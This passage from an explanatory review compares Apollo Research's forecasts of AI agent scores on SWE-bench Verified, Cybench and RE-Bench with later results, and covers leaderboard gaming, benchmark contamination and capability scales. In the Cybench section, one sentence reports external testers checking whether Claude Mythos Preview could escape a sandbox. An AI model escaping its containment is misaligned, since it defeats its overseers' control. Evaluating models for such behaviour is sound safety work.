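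The intervals also leave out errors in the Elo ratings. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, which is more than a year of progress on the fitted line. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. All seven models on the line above come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the effect on this forecast is probably limited. It would be a bigger problem if someone added newer models from the other three companies to the line.

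### The authors' own warnings

Apollo Research acknowledges that the forecasts are very uncertain because there are few frontier models. It also expects that better scaffolds than the public ones are possible. The three benchmarks cover only some of what agents do. They leave out, for example, web browsing and the use of ordinary computer programs, which other tests such as GAIA and OSWorld measure.

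The paper's most important warning concerns reasoning models such as o1, which use extra computation when answering. Nearly all the models in the data predate this approach and had improved mainly through larger and better pretraining. Some of its authors thought this made the forecasts too conservative, even the high-elicitation ones.

Apollo Research describes a high-elicitation agent built on o1 as the only data point that uses this kind of extra computation. This may be the agent that a co-founder of Weights & Biases, a maker of tools for AI developers, built in January 2025, which scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the best public result at the time. However, o1 and o1-mini are also in the low-elicitation data, as the last two points on the Elo line. The forecasts therefore include a little of the new trend, but two models released three months apart aren't enough to predict its pace.

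Reasoning models could make the forecasts too low at either step. Elo ratings might rise faster than the trend if voters prefer answers that a model has worked through at length. The second step could fail even if Elo stayed on trend, because developers had begun to train models directly on agent tasks, rewarding success. Such training can improve an agent's work on a codebase without making its chat answers more popular, in which case a curve fitted to older models would underestimate agent scores at every Elo rating. In July 2025, a 100-line Python scaffold scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, 11 points above the low-elicitation forecast for January 2026, an early sign that this forecast was too low.

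## How the forecasts compare with later results

By the end of 2025, agents had outscored four of the five forecasts for January 2026. Epoch AI published the year's best scores to settle a forecasting survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, in which 421 people predicted the best score on each benchmark by the end of 2025. Their predictions are a useful comparison because the respondents had much the same information as Pimpale and colleagues, whose paper came out a few weeks after the survey closed.

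| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The survey medians were off in the same directions, by slightly more. On RE-Bench, the survey respondents were almost exactly right, while Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was 0.40 too low.

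The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Even if it had scored zero on the other two, by doing no better than the starting code, its average would be 0.81, so the forecast was too low. The size of the error is less certain. The survey's baseline for 2024 was 0.61, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached by keeping the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task. The same model scored 0.51 in the data that Pimpale and colleagues used, so part of the gap between the forecast and the result probably comes from differences in elicitation.

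Epoch AI suggests that respondents underestimated Cybench because some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and many expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. But Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate the trend, and their forecast was also too low. This may be partly because their own runs have no Cybench score for o1, the strongest model in their data. The best of the others scored 20%. The US AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45%, but the survey's organisers didn't know about that result either.

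Other forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores were also inaccurate. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Extending Apollo's high-elicitation curve backwards from its two published points gives roughly 75% for mid-2025.

### When agents passed the thresholds

The most accurate threshold forecast was for SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues expected a high-elicitation agent to reach 90% around March 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reports 93.9%.

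However, progress was much less smooth than the fitted curve. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 audit, and then one model added 13 points. Anthropic gave that model only to selected partners for defensive security work. The forecast was accurate partly by luck, since without that model the best score in Anthropic's April comparison would have been 80.8% and the forecast would have looked too optimistic.

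The Cybench forecast was much too slow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, reports an average success rate of 93% for single attempts. Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks, so the score on the full set could be from 86% to 94%. It later found that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. In the corrected results, which cover 35 tasks, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100%. A model with that score needs to solve only one of the other five tasks to reach 90% on the full benchmark. Opus 4.6 therefore almost certainly passed the 90% threshold in February 2026, ten months before the central forecast and two months before the 95% interval began.

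Agents also passed the expert baseline on RE-Bench about a year earlier than forecast, provided that Gemini 3 Pro would have averaged at least 0.68 on the two missing tasks. The date is within the forecast's interval, but that interval spans almost eight years, so a result could easily fall inside it.

Two of the three bootstrap intervals contained the outcome, and the Cybench interval missed it. The survey respondents also had trouble with Cybench, where their 80% intervals contained the result only 70% of the time, compared with 87% for both SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Three outcomes are too few to judge the bootstrap's calibration, but the Cybench miss is still a warning, because resampling old models cannot produce a trend that none of them followed.

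### The forecast for simple scaffolds

The SWE-bench team runs a leaderboard on which every model uses the same small agent and the same prompt, conditions close to those of the low-elicitation forecast. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the top ten models. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast, and even Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, scored 70.0%. The recalculated low-elicitation curve doesn't reach 76.8% until about January 2027, so models were roughly a year ahead of it.

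Opus 4.5 might have scored lower with Apollo's scaffold, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16 points lower with it than with Anthropic's minimal one. If Opus 4.5 lost as much in log-odds, it would score about 63%. On that rough estimate, the difference between scaffolds explains more than half of the forecast's error, but the forecast would still have been too low.

Most of the leaderboard's top models also ran with a "high reasoning" setting. Pimpale and colleagues intended the low-elicitation forecast to exclude extra computation, which in early 2025 came mostly from scaffolds that organised repeated attempts. Models now do much of this work themselves, so they can use a lot of computation even with a simple scaffold.

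### Which step went wrong

Either step of the method could have caused the miss. The Elo line predicted a rating of about 1,400 for the best model of January 2026, or 65 points above o1's 1,335. But the sigmoid reaches 76.8% only at about 1,480, or 145 points above o1.

Raw ratings from a later leaderboard can't be compared with these numbers because the scale shifts, but the rating gap between a later model and o1 can be. If people preferred the best model of January 2026 to o1 about 59% of the time, the Elo line was right and the sigmoid caused the whole forecast error. A rate of about 70% would mean that the sigmoid was right and the Elo line was too flat.

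Even this comparison depends on the ratings being fair. In the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, private testing added 100 points, which is more than the 80 points separating the two explanations.

There is better evidence that the relationship between models and scaffolds changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29 points higher in the best public scaffold than in Apollo's simple one. Opus 4.5's best reported score was only 4 points higher than its score with the shared leaderboard agent. The gap also shrinks in log-odds, from 1.2 to 0.25, so it isn't just a result of scores bunching up near the top.

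Prompting also made little difference by then. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before attempting a fix. The score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. Elaborate scaffolds used to supply this kind of guidance, which newer models evidently need less.

The likely reason is that developers trained models to reason, use tools and check their own work. This is conjecture, because developers changed many things at once and these scores can't separate the effects. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Apollo's data, o1 scored 34% on SWE-bench Verified, almost exactly what its Elo rating predicted, and o1-mini scored 18%, below the predicted 25% or so. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, scored well above its prediction. Training on coding and tool use is therefore a stronger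 candidate than training on reasoning.

Scaffolds still matter on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% with a standard scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. In a test of optimising low-level machine-learning code, an experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best speedup from 190 to 427 times. RE-Bench has similar tasks, so a high-elicitation forecast for it could still differ a lot from a low-elicitation one.

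### What a SWE-bench score is worth

All the SWE-bench forecasts assume that scores can approach 100%. OpenAI's audit calls this into question because it found flawed tasks that make up about 16% of the benchmark. Most of these tasks had tests that required some detail of the original fix. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so an agent can write a working fix and still fail because it chose another name.

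With a ceiling of 84%, the low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 would have been about 52% instead of 54%, assuming the curve still matched the original at Elo ratings of 1260 and 1335. The high-elicitation forecast of 87% would have been impossible.

But Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so 84% was not a hard limit. It solved about 470 tasks, which means it passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Either many of these tasks were more solvable than OpenAI thought, or the model had learned the missing details in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of tasks are faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%.

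OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter in training, from the software's release notes.

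Anthropic disagrees about how much this matters for Mythos Preview. It had a Claude model compare every submitted fix with the official one and estimate the probability that the fix was memorised. It then removed the suspicious tasks and rescored its models. At its reference setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, that would leave at least 9.6 of the original 13.1 points.

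This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming than Opus 4.6. It is weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right score, because Anthropic tested the lead over its older models, which may also have memorised solutions. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

A correct forecast of a flawed score still helps predict when a benchmark will stop distinguishing between models, but it is a poor guide to what people can automate, which is what Pimpale and colleagues wanted to know. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified but solved only 21 of 45 tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour. It scored 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version that requires larger edits.

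High Cybench scores have similar limits. External testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on an industrial control environment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

### A capability scale built from benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's general capability score, a later alternative to Elo and PC-1. They estimate the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale:

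score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its ability is 0.5 units above the difficulty and α_b is 2, it scores σ(1), or 73%.

This is the same kind of curve as in the second step of Apollo's method, but the ability estimate comes from benchmark results instead of votes. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on benchmarks from both sets. Forecasters can also add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones, which avoids the saturation problem of PC-1.

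The ability scale from Ho and colleagues corrects some of Elo's errors in comparing agents. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost identical Elo ratings, but the scale gives Claude 1.97 and GPT-4o 1.77, which fits Claude's much better SWE-bench score. It also gives o1-mini 2.16, above Claude, although o1-mini was a far weaker agent in Apollo's runs. Across the seven models with an Elo rating, an ability estimate and a SWE-bench score from Apollo, the SWE-bench scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the ability scale and 0.53 with Elo. The difference is small, the sample is tiny, and the comparison favors the scale because SWE-bench Verified is one of its 38 benchmarks.

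Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability grew by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extrapolating across a change in training methods remains a problem even with a better metric. Their estimates rise from 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 1.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, or by 0.23 a year. Extending that line, ignoring the new reasoning models, would have given a forecast of about 2.15 for August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, has an estimated ability of 2.65. That forecast would have been too low by almost a year of progress at the overall rate of 0.55 units a year, an error similar to that of Apollo's low-elicitation forecast.

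Anthropic has used a variant of the scale to look for such changes. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. For its own frontier models, Anthropic fitted one line to the earlier part of the trend and another to the later part. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic split the data.

The acceleration seems real, but its size is very uncertain because the fit uses few models and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic attributes the change to advances by human researchers and doesn't know if the faster pace will continue. Forecasts that use the old slope and forecasts that use one up to four times as steep will give very different dates for the same threshold.

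The scale is also based on the assumption that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, and they give SWE-bench Verified as one exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than its general ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, perhaps because Anthropic concentrates more on coding than Google does.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested the assumption that one number can summarize a model's capabilities, using 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks for agents. A single component explained 79% of the variation in scores, much as Ruan and colleagues had found with older models. Zhu then hid each of these four benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. With linear methods, which were the most accurate, three factors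 predicted the scores better than one, but the improvement in squared error was only about 4% of the variance in scores. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. One number is therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasting agents, but it misses some differences between models that affect their scores.
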